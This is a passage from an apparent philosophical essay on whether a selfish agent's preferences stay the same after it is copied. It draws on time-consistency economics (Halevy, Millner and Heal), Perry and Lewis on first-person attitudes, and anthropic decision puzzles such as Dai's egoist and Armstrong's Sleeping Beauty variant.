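1. With stationarity and time invariance, invariance gives (x, t′ + a) ∼ₜ′ (y, t′ + b). Stationarity then lets us move the payments back while the comparison stays at t′, which gives (x, t + a) ∼ₜ′ (y, t + b). This is time consistency.
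2. With stationarity and time consistency, consistency gives (x, t + a) ∼ₜ′ (y, t + b). Stationarity moves the payments, which gives (x, t′ + a) ∼ₜ′ (y, t′ + b). This is time invariance.
3. With time consistency and time invariance, invariance gives (x, t′ + a) ∼ₜ′ (y, t′ + b). Consistency moves the comparison back to t, which gives (x, t′ + a) ∼ₜ (y, t′ + b). This is stationarity.

Each step is an "if and only if", so the argument also runs backwards.

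Each of these three people has only one of the properties. The first is the present-biased man. The second is a woman who, in week 0, discounts money by 5% for each week of delay, but by week 4 has run short of cash and discounts it by 20% per week. The third is a student who is leaving town after week 4, so he values money received up to then in full and any later money at four-fifths.

| | In week 0: $100 now or $110 in week 1? | In week 0: $100 in week 4 or $110 in week 5? | In week 4: $100 now or $110 in week 5? | Property |
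|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present-biased man | $100 | $110 | $100 | Time invariance |
| Woman short of cash | $110 | $110 | $100 | Stationarity |
| Student leaving town | $110 | $100 | $100 | Time consistency |

Stationarity requires the first and second answers to match, time consistency the second and third, and time invariance the first and third. If any two of these pairs match, all three answers are the same, so any two of the properties imply the third.

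The man and the woman both plan to wait for the $110 and then take the $100, so both are dynamically inconsistent. But he has kept the same rule, while she has changed hers. We can't tell these explanations apart from their choices about weeks 4 and 5 alone, just as we can't tell whether copy A's values changed from the fact that it kept the pot. For the man and the woman, the answer to the first question in the table is enough to show which explanation applies to each.

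### How people answered the three questions

Halevy asked first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia these three questions during their regular tutorials. He chose this setting so that collecting a later payment would take no extra effort and students would have less reason to doubt that it would come.

Each student filled in lists of choices. One list offered $100 immediately or a later payment in a week, with the later payment varying by line from $99 to $110. The amount at which a student switched to the later payment showed how much they wanted for waiting. Another list offered $100 in four weeks or a varying amount in five. Four weeks later, the students came back and chose again between immediate payment and payment the next week. Other lists used $10 instead of $100. A coin toss determined whether a student's earlier or later choices about weeks 4 and 5 would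 count, so students had a reason to take both seriously.

In this design, students might repeat their earlier answers just to avoid gambling on the coin toss, which would make them look more consistent than they were. Halevy therefore ran a second version with other students, who returned after five weeks. He didn't tell them beforehand that they would choose again, and for that pair of dates only the later choices counted.

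He counted a property as present when the two relevant switching points were equal. For the $100 lists, the students divided as follows.

| Properties that the choices satisfied | Main experiment | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 41 | 22 |
| Only time invariance | 12 | 6 |
| Only stationarity | 25 | 12 |
| Only time consistency | 15 | 3 |
| None | 24 | 16 |
| Total | 117 | 59 |

In the main experiment, 61 of the 117 students were time-inconsistent, and 25 of these 61 had stationary preferences, like the woman who ran short of cash. If we ignore one-dollar differences between switching points, which could arise by chance when a student is nearly indifferent, the count is 24 of 47. Halevy summarized this as about half, which is fair for the main experiment, but the second version gives 12 of 34, or 10 of 26 ignoring one-dollar differences.

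The present-biased man's pattern was rare. Only three students in the main experiment and five in the second version kept the same rule in both sessions and were less patient about immediate payments than about distant ones. Of the 61 inconsistent students in the main experiment, 37 were less willing to wait when the date came than they had planned to be and 24 were more willing, a split that chance could explain.

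Halevy suspected that some of the students who changed their rule did so because they needed cash. In the main experiment, 25 students took the immediate $100 on every line of a list in at least one session, and only four of them made time-invariant choices. But need for cash doesn't seem to explain all the inconsistency. With these 25 students left out, 41 were still time-inconsistent, and 15 of those 41 had stationary preferences.

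The experiment used money, which students don't have to spend in the week they receive it, so we may learn little from it about how they would schedule pleasures or chores. Other researchers found time-inconsistent choices about effort but not about money. Halevy thought this might be because they had run the two parts of their study differently.

Halevy's results are at least a reason not to treat "dynamically inconsistent" as a synonym for "present-biased". Some inconsistent people keep following one rule stated in terms of "now", while others adopt a new rule. An agent can therefore be dynamically inconsistent even if its values haven't changed.

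### Should we want consistency or invariance?

The preferences of a person who discounts at a constant rate are both time-consistent and time-invariant, so the two properties are easy to confuse. In *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, Millner and Heal (2018) considered a group whose members each discount at a constant rate, but not all at the same rate, and that ranks plans by a weighted sum of its members' utilities. They proved that if at least two members with different rates always have some weight, the group's ranking can be time-consistent or time-invariant, but not both.

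Suppose a group gives equal weight today to two people, one who values each year half as much as the year before and one who values it nine-tenths as much. For next year's rankings to agree with today's, the group must multiply each person's weight by that person's discount factor. The new weights are in the ratio 0.5 to 0.9, or about 36% and 64%, and the impatient person's weight keeps falling in later years. If the group instead keeps the weights equal, it uses the same rule every year but will sometimes reverse its earlier rankings.

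Other economists had concluded that groups like this must be time-inconsistent unless one member dictates the choice. Millner and Heal replied that these economists had included time invariance in their definition of time consistency. A group that gives up time invariance can still be time-consistent.

Millner and Heal gave two examples to show that people sometimes prefer time consistency and sometimes time invariance. In the first, identical twins, Ada and Bertha, inherit a fortune on their sixtieth birthday, and a planner divides it equally. Ada spends her share quickly and Bertha saves hers. Ten years later, a time-invariant planner ignores the past and gives Ada some of Bertha's savings to make their holdings equal again. A time-consistent planner leaves the original division alone. Millner and Heal thought most people would side with the time-consistent planner, since Ada has already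 had the benefit of her money.

In the other example, a country discovers an oil deposit that will last for generations. The people alive in each period decide how much to extract, and some of them care more than others about those who will come later. Millner and Heal thought time invariance was a more plausible description here, because each generation, like the last, would probably decide by its own views and not be bound by earlier plans. They were predicting what people would do, without claiming it would be right. The two examples differ in a way that matters for forking, because the twins are there throughout, whereas the people who decide about the oil keep changing.

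Schwarz, in *Time consistency and stationarity*, argued that stationarity has no intuitive appeal. Suppose you like an occasional glass of wine but don't want one every day. You had none yesterday and will have none tomorrow, so you would like one today. You also know that you will have wine in nine days, so you would rather not have it in ten. Your preference about wine depends on how far away the day is, which violates stationarity, but there is nothing wrong with it. When day 10 comes, you will still prefer not to have wine that day, so you are time-consistent.

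You must then violate time invariance, because Halevy proved that time consistency and time invariance together imply stationarity. Today you prefer "wine today" to "no wine today", and on day 10 you don't. But your basic attitude to wine hasn't changed, because on both dates you want wine on days that don't follow a day with wine.

Schwarz concluded that Halevy's time invariance is less harmless than it looks, because it ignores what comes before and after the day in question. If we describe the options as whole sequences of days with and without wine, including past days, the apparent change disappears. Halevy had written that he placed no restriction on how payments at different times affect one another. Schwarz replied that talking about a preference for X at one time over Y at another already assumes that what happens at other times makes no difference.

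His objection does not explain away the present-biased man's inconsistency, since $100 in week 4 and $110 in week 5 can be part of the same two histories at both dates. But it shows that an agent may seem to have changed its preferences only because someone described its options in too little detail.

### One agent, with options it can name twice

All of these definitions compare an agent's ranking at one time with the same agent's ranking at another. The subscript on ≽ gives the date of the ranking but not whose it is. That is enough when one person lives from week 0 to week 4. After a fork, anyone applying the outcome test must first decide whether to compare the earlier ranking with A's, B's or both.

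Strotz had doubts about treating even an ordinary person as a single agent over time. He called such a person an "infinity of individuals" and compared him to brothers who share the income from an estate. The oldest living brother always divides the money, and everyone knows that one brother will die each year, starting with the oldest. He cares about the others, but he gives some of them more weight than the next head of the family will. He might therefore set up a trust that nobody can undo, or give extra to his favourites while he can. Strotz thought the same problem arises within one life and leaves no clear answer to whose wishes an outsider should respect. Still, the brothers take charge one at a time, as a person's successive selves do.

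The definitions also require options that the agent can identify by the same description at both times. For the present-biased man, "$100 in week 4" refers to the same payment in week 0 and in week 4, but "$100 now" refers to a different payment on each date. If we compared his preferences between "$100 now" and "$110 next week" on the two dates, we would be testing for time invariance, and he would pass. An agent about to fork can use the same two kinds of description, "copy A has 100 units" and "I have 100 units".

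## Is it the same preference before and after the fork?

The agent before the fork and its copies, A and B, could all say "I want the 100 units". If they share more than the wording, there must be one thing that all three want. It can't be an outcome, because no outcome gives all 100 units to both copies. In 1979 the philosophers John Perry and David Lewis each published a paper about first-person thoughts like this one, and together the papers make the best case that such a thing exists.

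### What "I" adds to a thought

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry recalled following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, hoping to tell the shopper with the torn sack that he was making a mess. The trail got thicker with each lap, until Perry realised that he was the shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and straightened the sack only when he came to believe "I am making a mess". The belief that John Perry was making a mess wouldn't explain why he stopped unless he also believed "I am John Perry", which again contains "I".

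Perry concluded that we should distinguish the state a believer is in from what he believes by being in it. Everyone who sees sugar on the floor and thinks "I am making a mess" is in the same state, and it leads each of them to check his own cart. But their beliefs differ, because each is about a different shopper. *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (Perry 2022) calls this kind of arrangement efficient, since a single design can serve millions of creatures in different places. The same arm movement, for example, relieves a different itch in each person who makes it.

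A and B come out of the fork in the same selfish state, inherited from the earlier agent, which leads each copy to try to get the pot for itself. But if desires work as Perry thought beliefs do, the copies share that state but want different things.

Perry also noticed that a person's states usually change so that his beliefs can stay the same. Someone with a meeting at noon thinks "it will begin", then "it is beginning", then "it has begun", and so keeps the same belief about noon. Rip Van Winkle slept for twenty years and woke with his states unchanged. He therefore had a new set of beliefs, mostly false, such as that he was a young man.

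A's desire is like Rip Van Winkle's beliefs, in that the state has stayed the same while its object has moved. If it were like the belief about the meeting, A would have adjusted its words to keep the earlier wish, and would now say "I want half, and I want the other copy to have half". (Rip Van Winkle's beliefs went wrong because they no longer fitted the world. A desire doesn't have to fit the world, so it's less clear that A's desire has gone wrong.)

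### Wanting to have a property

Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, went further than Perry and made the shared thing the object of the attitude. Most philosophers held that people believe or want propositions, which Lewis understood as sets of possible worlds. He proposed instead that to believe something is to ascribe a property to oneself, and to want something is to want to have a property. A person who wants to be wealthy wants the property of being wealthy. One who wants a world without avoidable misery wants the property of living in such a world, so the new account covers whatever the old one did.

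Lewis argued that we can desire more than the truth of propositions. He imagined two gods, one who throws manna from the tallest mountain and one who throws thunderbolts from the coldest. Both know exactly which world they live in, so they know every true proposition, but neither knows which god he is. Suppose they also like this world exactly as it is and don't mind which of them they are. If one of them began wanting to be the god on the tallest mountain, he would have a new desire, but he wouldn't want any further proposition to be true, since he already wanted the world to be exactly as it is.

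Another of Lewis's examples comes closer to what A needs, because it follows one desire through time. While writing, he was looking forward to being done with graduate admissions the next Wednesday. He expected to sit by the fire that evening, still wanting the chore to be over, and to be content because it was. The truth of a proposition about when admissions ended couldn't be what would make him content, because his earlier selves knew that proposition too and weren't content. Lewis concluded that he wanted, both before and after, the property of being located after the end of admissions.

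In the same way, the agent before the fork, A and B could all want the property of having 100 units. Lewis thought we say what somebody believes or wants mainly to describe the state of his head and what it causes him to do. He therefore held that Heimson believed just what Hume did if his head matched Hume's in every relevant way. Just after a fork, A and B match about as closely as two agents can.

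Lewis also thought that decision theory would barely have to change. Utilities would attach to centred worlds, and the rest would go on as before. For the pot, write U(x, i) for the utility of outcome x to someone at i's standpoint. With the square-root utility of the running example,

U(x, i) = √(what i holds in x).

The fork doesn't alter this function at all.

### One rule, two utility functions

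The opposite description starts from the same formula. U takes two inputs, an outcome and a standpoint, so it can't rank outcomes until someone supplies a standpoint. This was Robert Miles's point about Skalse's two copies of one program. Filling in A gives one function and filling in B gives another:

u_A(x) = U(x, A) and u_B(x) = U(x, B).

Before the fork, an agent that averages over its copies ranks outcomes by ½u_A + ½u_B, which differs from both u_A and u_B. If a utility function is what ranks outcomes, the agent's utility function has changed after the fork.

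In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2011) drew the same distinction between preferences in "pronoun" form and in "referent" form. Two nationalists who live in different places may both believe "my country right or wrong", but their preferences differ once "my" is replaced with what it refers to. Armstrong said that selfish copies also phrase their preferences identically but have different ones, because they disagree about which states of the world are better.

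Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has worked on decision theory, took the same side in passing. He argued that an agent with the same information and utility function shouldn't decide differently at different times, just as 2 + 2 shouldn't have different answers in Dallas and Minneapolis. But he made an exception for agents that are "selfish with temporal deixis", because he held that their utility functions do change. Deixis is the linguists' term for how indexicals work. Yudkowsky was thinking of "now", but his remark applies equally to "I" after a fork.

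Neither of them concluded that a selfish agent is irrational. Armstrong's consistency principle is that an agent can commit itself to a future decision, but he made an exception for future copies with different preferences. He applied this exception to selfish copies, even when they are the same agent at different moments. So people can excuse A either by holding that its preference changed or by holding that it didn't.

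Both descriptions seem right because "same preference" has two uses. In *What is the Problem of De Se Attitudes?*, Ninan argues that philosophers have used the content of an attitude both to explain what people do and to say when people agree, and that no single content can serve both purposes for first-person attitudes (usually called *de se*, Latin for "about oneself"). He also applies the idea of agreement to desires, so that two people who both want Elizabeth Warren to run for president agree, in that respect, on how they would like things to be.

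A and B both want to have the pot, which explains why each would take it if it could. But they disagree on how they would like things to be, and so do A and the agent before the fork. Lewis's property gives them a shared desire that explains action, but economists define dynamic consistency as agreement between earlier and later rankings. So we can accept everything Lewis said and still ask whether A agrees with its earlier self.

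### No earlier ranking agrees with both copies

The pair (a, b) denotes the outcome in which A holds a units and B holds b. The square-root function gives the following rankings.

| Who is ranking | (50, 50) | (100, 0) | (0, 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent before the fork | 7.07 | 5 | 5 |
| Copy A | 7.07 | 10 | 0 |
| Copy B | 7.07 | 0 | 10 |

A prefers (100, 0) to (0, 100), and B prefers (0, 100) to (100, 0), though both follow the same rule. Because their preferences are opposite, any ranking of these two outcomes that the agent had before the fork must differ from at least one of theirs.

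1. If it put (100, 0) above (0, 100), it disagrees with B.
2. If it put (0, 100) above (100, 0), it disagrees with A.
3. If it was indifferent, it disagrees with both, since the outcome test counts it as a difference when indifference turns into a preference.

So no earlier ranking passes the outcome test against both copies. This result requires only that each copy would rather have everything than nothing. It doesn't depend on the square root, on an even chance of being either copy, or on how their interests are combined. Even the agent with linear utility fails the test, although it had no preference for sharing to reverse.

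A mostly unselfish agent can also fail the outcome test. Suppose each copy gives 60% of its concern to itself and 40% to the other. A then values sharing the pot at 7.07, keeping everything at 6, and B getting everything at 4. A shares the pot, as the earlier agent planned, so it passes the plan test for this choice. But A still prefers (100, 0) to (0, 100), and B prefers the reverse. The outcome test therefore fails many agents whose copies would both choose to share this pot.

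To pass, both copies must rank every outcome alike. Suppose their rule is stated only in terms of "I" and "the other copy", with no mention of A or B. Then swapping the two holdings and swapping the two copies must cancel out:

A likes (a, b) at least as much as (b, a) if and only if B likes (b, a) at least as much as (a, b).

If the copies rank outcomes alike, we can replace B with A in the second half. A then likes (a, b) at least as much as (b, a) if and only if it likes (b, a) at least as much as (a, b). Assuming A can compare the two outcomes, at least one of these must be true, so both are. A is therefore indifferent about which copy gets which share, which makes it impartial between itself and B.

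Impartial copies won't necessarily share this pot. They will if they add or average their utilities, but if they care only about the size of the larger holding, they will want one copy to have everything, no matter which.

The other way to pass is to use a rule that names a particular copy. If the agent before the fork wanted A to have as much as possible, and both copies still want this, all three agree. But B wouldn't be selfish, because it would give A its last unit.

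*Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (2015) runs into a similar limit in defining what it is for a physical structure to have a utility function. It points out that if the function applies to the whole history of the world, a structure can't have preferences about itself without also having them about identical structures in the same place. A history, like an outcome, doesn't include a "me". A function over histories could still tell A from B by their locations, but that amounts to naming one of them.

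Physicists have argued about whether rationality requires agreement across a fork. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, a measurement leaves an observer with several descendants, who see different results in branches with different weights. David Wallace argued that a rational agent must treat these weights like probabilities, and one of his axioms was diachronic consistency, which ties an agent's preferences to those of his descendants. *Has the Born rule been proven?* (2009) questions whether violating this axiom is irrational. It argues that an agent who obeys Wallace's conclusion must care about the weights of the branches ahead of him, but that his descendants won't care about them. Few people even know the weight of the branch they are in. If this is right, an agent and his descendants can reasonably have different concerns.

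### Describing the options in the first person

Someone who thinks the preference stays fixed could object to naming A and B in the outcomes. A selfish agent doesn't care about A or B as such, so the outcomes should be described as "I get everything", "we share" and "I get nothing". A ranks them in that order, and the agent before the fork never ranked "I get everything" below sharing.

Before the fork, "I get everything" wasn't a single option for the agent, because it describes (100, 0) if the speaker turns out to be A and (0, 100) if it turns out to be B. The agent could consider "A gets everything", and it ranked that below sharing. After the fork, A ranks the same option, described the same way, above sharing. The first-person list leaves this comparison out.

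It is also unclear whether the agent and A want the same property. Lewis discussed an insomniac who knows all about his life but lies awake wondering what time it is, and concluded that a brief slice of the person does the wondering. The slice just before a fork has two futures. If A is going to keep everything, this slice has both the property of being followed by a copy with 100 units and the property of being followed by a copy with none. To say whether the slice is getting what it wants, we need a rule for how each copy's fortunes count towards its own, which Lewis didn't need when waiting for Wednesday because he had only one Wednesday evening ahead of him.

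A better version of the defence uses centred worlds. Suppose the agent can make sense of "I am A" before the fork, and we ask it to compare "A keeps everything, and I am A" with "we share, and I am A". It values them at 10 and 7.07, as A does. If we replace "I am A" with "I am B" in both, it values them at 0 and 7.07, as B does. The earlier agent thus agrees with each copy about every centred world. On this defence, the named outcomes left out something the agent cares about, as Schwarz thought Halevy's dated payments did.

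But the present-biased man passes this test too. Even in week 0, he can rank "$100 today, and it is week 4" above "$110 in a week, and it is week 4". Any agent that applies one rule from every standpoint will pass, because the test checks only whether the rule is the same. It is a version of Halevy's time invariance, extended from dates to people. Economists who call the man dynamically inconsistent already accept that his rule hasn't changed.

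Anyone who says that the man is dynamically inconsistent but A is not must therefore find a relevant difference between "it is week 4" and "I am A". One possible difference is that the man always knows what week it is, whereas the agent may not be able to know which copy it will be.

### What if first-person attitudes are nothing special?

Some philosophers think that Perry's and Lewis's examples don't require a new account of belief and desire. Ofra Magidor calls the view that they do "the myth of the de se", and her main target is Lewis's shift from possible worlds to centred ones. In a 2013 book, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever rewrote Perry's story without the "I". A shopper looks for Clark Kent to tell him that he is making a mess. She keeps passing Superman, finally realises that he is Clark Kent, and tells him to clean up. Her change of belief explains her change of behaviour just as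 Perry's did.

Philosophers have known about cases like hers since Gottlob Frege asked how someone could rationally believe something about the evening star and deny it of the morning star, when both are Venus. He answered that the two names have different senses, which are roughly different ways of presenting the same object. If "I" is just another way of presenting an object, whatever explains Frege's case will also explain Perry's, and we don't need Lewis's properties.

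Andreas Stokke separates two claims that the sceptics reject: that people need first-person thoughts to act intentionally, and that such thoughts require a new theory of attitudes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scepticism About Essential Indexicality & Agency*, Cappelen and Dever accept that an "I" thought leads the messy shopper to act, but deny that every explanation of action needs one. Perry wrote in 2022 that critics had misunderstood him, and that he had never claimed a belief must contain an inner word for "now" or "I" to move anyone to act. For the fork, the claim about theories of attitudes matters more, because the one thing A, B and the earlier agent all want is one of Lewis's new objects.

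Torre and Weber (2019), in *De Se Puzzles and Frege Puzzles*, reply that the two kinds of case differ. The standard Fregean account implies that a full objective description of the world would tell the shopper that Clark Kent is Superman. But Perry could learn every objective fact about the messy shopper without learning that he was the messy shopper. A bystander could also share each of the shopper's thoughts about Superman, but not Perry's thought "I am making a mess", which would be false of her. If Perry's trousers caught fire, thinking "I am on fire" would make him drop and roll, while a bystander who thought "he is on fire" might go to find an extinguisher.

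Torre and Weber also revise the story of the two gods so that each knows which god he is. Neither is confused about who anybody is, so this doesn't look like a Frege-style case. They agree on every objective fact, yet one thinks "I am on the highest mountain" and the other thinks "I am on the coldest". Similarly, after the fork, A and B can agree completely about who is who and who holds the pot, and still one is glad and the other isn't. This seems to be the best reply to the sceptics, at least for copies.

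It doesn't follow that A wants what the earlier agent wanted. On Torre and Weber's account, the first-person cases challenge two assumptions taken together, that different people can share a thought and that a thought is true or false for everyone alike. Lewis kept the first and gave up the second. Someone could instead keep the second and give up the first, holding that when A thinks "I want the 100 units", it has a desire that only A could have. Then B doesn't have that desire, and it's hard to see how the agent before the fork could have had it either. So the claim that the preference stays fixed depends on Lewis's solution in particular, as well as on an answer to the sceptics.

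If the sceptics are right, A wants A to have the pot and B wants B to have it, and these are different desires with different objects. The copies would still have something in common. Cappelen and Dever discuss two people in different places who each hear the same kind of sound coming from the left. As Miguel Ángel Sebastián reports in the same journal issue as Perry's 2022 paper, Cappelen and Dever deny that the two experiences need a common content. The two people share only the fact that each hears the sound as coming from his or her own left. Likewise, each copy wants the pot for itself, and one could say something similar about the agent they came from. On this view, A is as selfish as it was before the fork, but it doesn't want the same thing.

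## Does learning which copy one is explain the change?

Unlike the present-biased man, a copy can say that it has learned something, namely which copy it is. Perhaps A's change is like that of someone with a raffle ticket. Someone who holds one of the two tickets for a $100 prize might sell it for $60 before the draw. Once she hears that she has won, she won't take less than $100, but nobody thinks her preferences have changed, because she has simply learned what the ticket is worth.

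Dai's case of the egoist is a good test of this reply because its numbers are simple. One copy (the chooser) either takes 1 unit of pleasure or gives the other copy 2.

| | Chooser gives | Chooser takes |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fork, with an even chance of being either copy | ½ × 0 + ½ × 2 = 1 | ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½ |
| After learning "I am the chooser" | 0 | 1 |

The change follows the evidence, as one would expect of learning. If the egoist gives probability p to being the chooser, giving is worth 2(1 − p) to it and taking is worth p, so it prefers giving as long as p is below 2/3. A copy that wakes with no idea which copy it is therefore still hopes that the chooser will give. If a clue makes it 60% sure that it is the chooser, giving is worth 0.8 and taking 0.6, so its preference stays the same. At 80%, giving is worth 0.4 and taking 0.8, so it now prefers taking.

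But the chooser who takes the 1 unit abandons the egoist's plan, whereas the woman who picks up her umbrella in the rain follows the plan she made the night before.

### Why ordinary news leaves a good plan alone

The value of the woman's plan for her umbrella has a separate term for each kind of weather:

V = 0.1 × u(what she does in the rain) + 0.9 × u(what she does on a dry day) = 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.6

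If she changes what she plans to do in the rain, only the rain term changes, so her best plan combines her best act for rain with her best act for a dry day. When she wakes up to rain, the dry-day term stops mattering, but the same act still makes the rain term largest.

The egoist's sum looks similar:

V = ½ × u(what the chooser gets) + ½ × u(what the other copy gets)

Here, though, a single act determines both terms. The egoist preferred giving only because it raises the other copy's term from 0 to 1. A copy that learns it is the chooser drops that term, so it no longer has a reason to give.

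Unlike the woman, the egoist can't plan for each possibility separately. If it could, it would take the 1 unit if it turned out to be the chooser and receive the 2 units if it turned out to be the other copy, which would be worth 1.5 units on average. But this plan requires the chooser to both take the 1 unit and give the 2, and it can only do one of these.

After the fork, "I am the chooser" is true of one copy and "I am the other copy" is true of the other, so they aren't rival possibilities like a wet morning and a dry one. When a copy learns that it is the chooser, the other copy still exists and would still enjoy the 2 units.

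So waiting for the news helps the woman but hurts the egoist. The egoist expects 1 if it can settle the choice before the fork, but only ½ if it leaves the choice to the chooser.

The point about the woman's plan is quite general. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, cite a well-known result that, for an agent that never forgets what it knew or did, a plan is best at the start if and only if it is still best at every later point it reaches. The result assumes a single agent that maximises expected utility and keeps the same preferences over final outcomes throughout.

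The chooser has forgotten nothing, but the result still doesn't apply to it, because the case doesn't meet the conditions under which news is harmless to a plan. If we draw the fork as a tree in which chance decides which copy "I" will be, an act on the chooser's branch would have to change the payoff on the other branch, which trees don't allow. If we instead draw a tree in which both copies certainly exist and the outcomes list what each copy gets, the tree is ordinary, but the egoist and the chooser rank its outcomes differently.

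An act can affect another possibility without any copying, but only in an unusual arrangement such as counterfactual mugging, the coin toss that Dai's 2011 post relied on. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. On tails, it asks you for money. On heads, it pays you a larger sum, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, you would like to be someone who pays, but once you see tails, you would rather keep your money. According to *Where do selfish values come from?*, the same two designs for a selfish agent whose copies come into conflict also refuse to pay.

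A commenter on the LessWrong post *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents* explained why such problems are rare. If you observe something that rules out a possibility, you would usually have observed something else had that possibility been real, so you can plan a different act for that case. Normally, your act in one case can affect the outcome in the other only if something like a predictor is involved. A fork needs no predictor, because the chooser can affect the other copy just by handing something over.

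### Two strangers and a coin

Selfish people often agree to share before they know who will be lucky, and it isn't puzzling that the lucky ones later want to keep everything. The egoist may seem to be in the same position.

Suppose two selfish strangers, Ruth and Omar, toss a fair coin to decide which of them will be the chooser. The chooser has the same options as before, to take 1 unit or give the other person 2. Ruth can plan only what she herself will do if the coin picks her. Before the toss, her plans have these values for her:

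| Ruth's plan if she is the chooser | If Omar plans to give | If Omar plans to take |
|---|---|---|
| Give | 1 | 0 |
| Take | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Ruth does better by 0.5 if she plans to take, whatever Omar plans. If the coin then makes her the chooser, taking is still better, so she doesn't reverse her plan. The same is true of Omar.

Ruth and Omar would both sign a contract requiring whichever of them became the chooser to give. Each expects 1 with the contract but only 0.5 without it, because without it either of them would take. If the coin then picks Ruth, she will wish she hadn't signed, just as people regret paying insurance premiums after a year without a fire. But she always ranked "I am the chooser and I take" above "I am the chooser and I give", and she still does. She agreed to give if chosen only because Omar promised the same in return.

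The egoist wants the chooser to give even though it gets no promise in return. When Ruth signs, she accepts a loss in one possible world for a larger gain to herself in another. The egoist instead hopes that one copy will lose something so that a different copy can gain, and both copies exist in the actual world.

In a comment on Armstrong's *Anthropic Decision Theory IV* (2011), a reader called Manfred tested this by imagining a bigger group of ten selfish strangers and a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, one of them, picked at random, becomes a decider. If it lands tails, nine do. A lone decider gets $100 for saying "yea" and $700 for saying "nay". Each of nine deciders gets $1,000 for "yea" and $700 for "nay". Nobody learns how the coin landed.

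Beforehand, planning to say "yea" is worth ½ × 0.1 × 100 + ½ × 0.9 × 1,000, or $455, and planning to say "nay" is worth $350. Someone who then learns that she is a decider can be 90% sure that the coin landed tails, so "yea" is worth $910 to her and "nay" $700. Both values have doubled because she had an even chance of becoming a decider and now she is one. She has learned a lot about her own position, and she is as selfish as Dai's egoist, but she still ranks "yea" above "nay".

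### What Sleeping Beauty would pay for a ticket

Armstrong's post was about the Sleeping Beauty problem, a standard puzzle about self-locating information. In the relevant version, a machine tosses a fair coin. On heads, it creates one person, Beauty, in Room 1. On tails, it creates two identical Beauties, one in Room 1 and one in Room 2. No Beauty can tell which room she is in or whether there is another Beauty. Dai asked Armstrong how much a selfish Beauty should pay for a ticket worth $1 on heads if somebody told her she was in Room 1.

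Armstrong first worked out what she would want before hearing this. Suppose she considers committing herself to buy the ticket at a price of x dollars if she learns that she is in Room 1. On heads, she gains 1 − x. On tails, there is an even chance that she is in Room 2 and never has to pay, so on average she loses x/2. She should commit herself if

(1 − x) − x/2 > 0, which means x < 2/3.

Once she knows that she is in Room 1, tails would cost her the full price. She should now buy only if

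(1 − x) − x > 0, which means x < 1/2.

At a price of 60 cents, she would therefore plan to buy the ticket and then refuse it.

Armstrong argued that the news changes Beauty's utility as well as her information. If the coin landed tails, her utility used to be the average of what the two Beauties got, and now it is only what the Beauty in Room 1 gets. This would answer the reply about learning, because selfish agents who find out who they are do learn something, but they also stop caring about what the other copy gets.

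He seems right that the information alone can't explain the lower price. Suppose Beauty treats her room like any other unknown fact. She starts by assigning 50% to heads, 25% to tails and Room 1, and 25% to tails and Room 2. The news rules out Room 2, which leaves heads twice as likely as tails, so she should still pay up to 2/3. Her purchases in Room 1 don't cost the Beauty in Room 2 anything, so she keeps her plan after the news, as she would keep a plan about umbrellas. The price falls to 1/2 only if she also doubles the weight she gives to losing money on tails.

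Dai thought something must be wrong with a rule that required this, because it seemed to fail even without copies. Suppose experimenters take 100 people off the street, including you, and toss a coin. They tell 99 people how it landed and tell the remaining one the opposite. You hear "heads". How much should you pay for a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed heads?

As Dai understood Armstrong's rule, you would pay only up to $0.50, although the obvious limit is $0.99. Under the rule, a selfish person averages over everyone who might be her, which here means everyone who heard "heads". If the coin landed heads, there are 99 such people and they gain 1 − x on average. If it landed tails, there is one and she loses x. Taking the average removes the difference between 99 people and one, which lowers the limit to $0.50. Dai added that an agent following this rule would change its betting odds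 only if the evidence ruled out a possible world altogether. In an infinite universe, where everything that can happen does happen somewhere, it would never change them.

Armstrong replied that averaging over all 100 people gives $0.99, as it should. Dai said that this wasn't the average Armstrong had used for Beauty. Armstrong's preliminary answer was that anyone who averages only over the people who heard "heads" must also account for how much more likely those people were to hear it if the coin really landed heads. The two then continued the discussion in a private chat.

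This correction restores $0.99, but it also seems to undo the change in Beauty's price. She was certain to hear "Room 1" if the coin landed heads, but had only a one-half chance of hearing it if the coin landed tails. Hearing it therefore makes heads twice as likely as tails, and she pays up to 2/3 both before and after she hears it. Armstrong could answer that the cases needn't work the same way, because the 100 people exist however the coin lands, whereas the second Beauty exists only on tails. Even so, his Beauty example is weaker evidence than it first appears that learning who one is changes one's utility.

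The fork avoids this difficulty. Both copies will certainly exist, so learning "I am the chooser" gives no evidence about what the world is like, and there are no odds about the world to get wrong. The egoist's even chance of being either copy is debatable, but any chance below 2/3 of being the chooser produces the same reversal.

### Advice from a gnome

Armstrong had argued that a selfish Beauty who doesn't know which room she is in should pay up to $1/2 for a ticket that pays $1 on tails. *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents* argued that she should pay up to $2/3.

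The post's argument places a gnome in each of the two rooms before the coin toss. If a human appears in a gnome's room, the gnome adopts her goals and advises her. The gnome doesn't know which room it is in, so it starts with four equally likely possibilities, one for each combination of room and coin. No human appears in Room 2 if the coin lands heads, so a gnome that sees a human can rule out that combination. Two of the remaining three possibilities are tails, so the gnome should advise paying up to 2/3. For the gnome, this is ordinary learning, because it was there all along. According to the post, there seems to be no reason for a selfish human to ignore the advice.

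Following the same gnome's advice would keep Beauty from changing her mind about the ticket Dai asked about, which pays on heads. Before the gnome knows its room, it considers Room 1 with heads and Room 1 with tails equally likely, so it advises paying up to 1/2 in Room 1. It gives the same advice after learning that it is in Room 1. A Beauty who follows the gnome pays up to 1/2 throughout, and one who treats her room as an ordinary unknown fact pays up to 2/3 throughout. Armstrong's Beauty changes her mind because she starts with one of these prices and ends with the other.

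One commenter noticed this kind of instability in Armstrong's price for the tails ticket. In the commenter's version, a lone human is equally likely to appear in either room. The room doesn't affect what the ticket pays, but someone who was willing to pay up to 1/2 would raise her limit to 2/3 on learning which room she was in, while someone who started at 2/3 would stay there.

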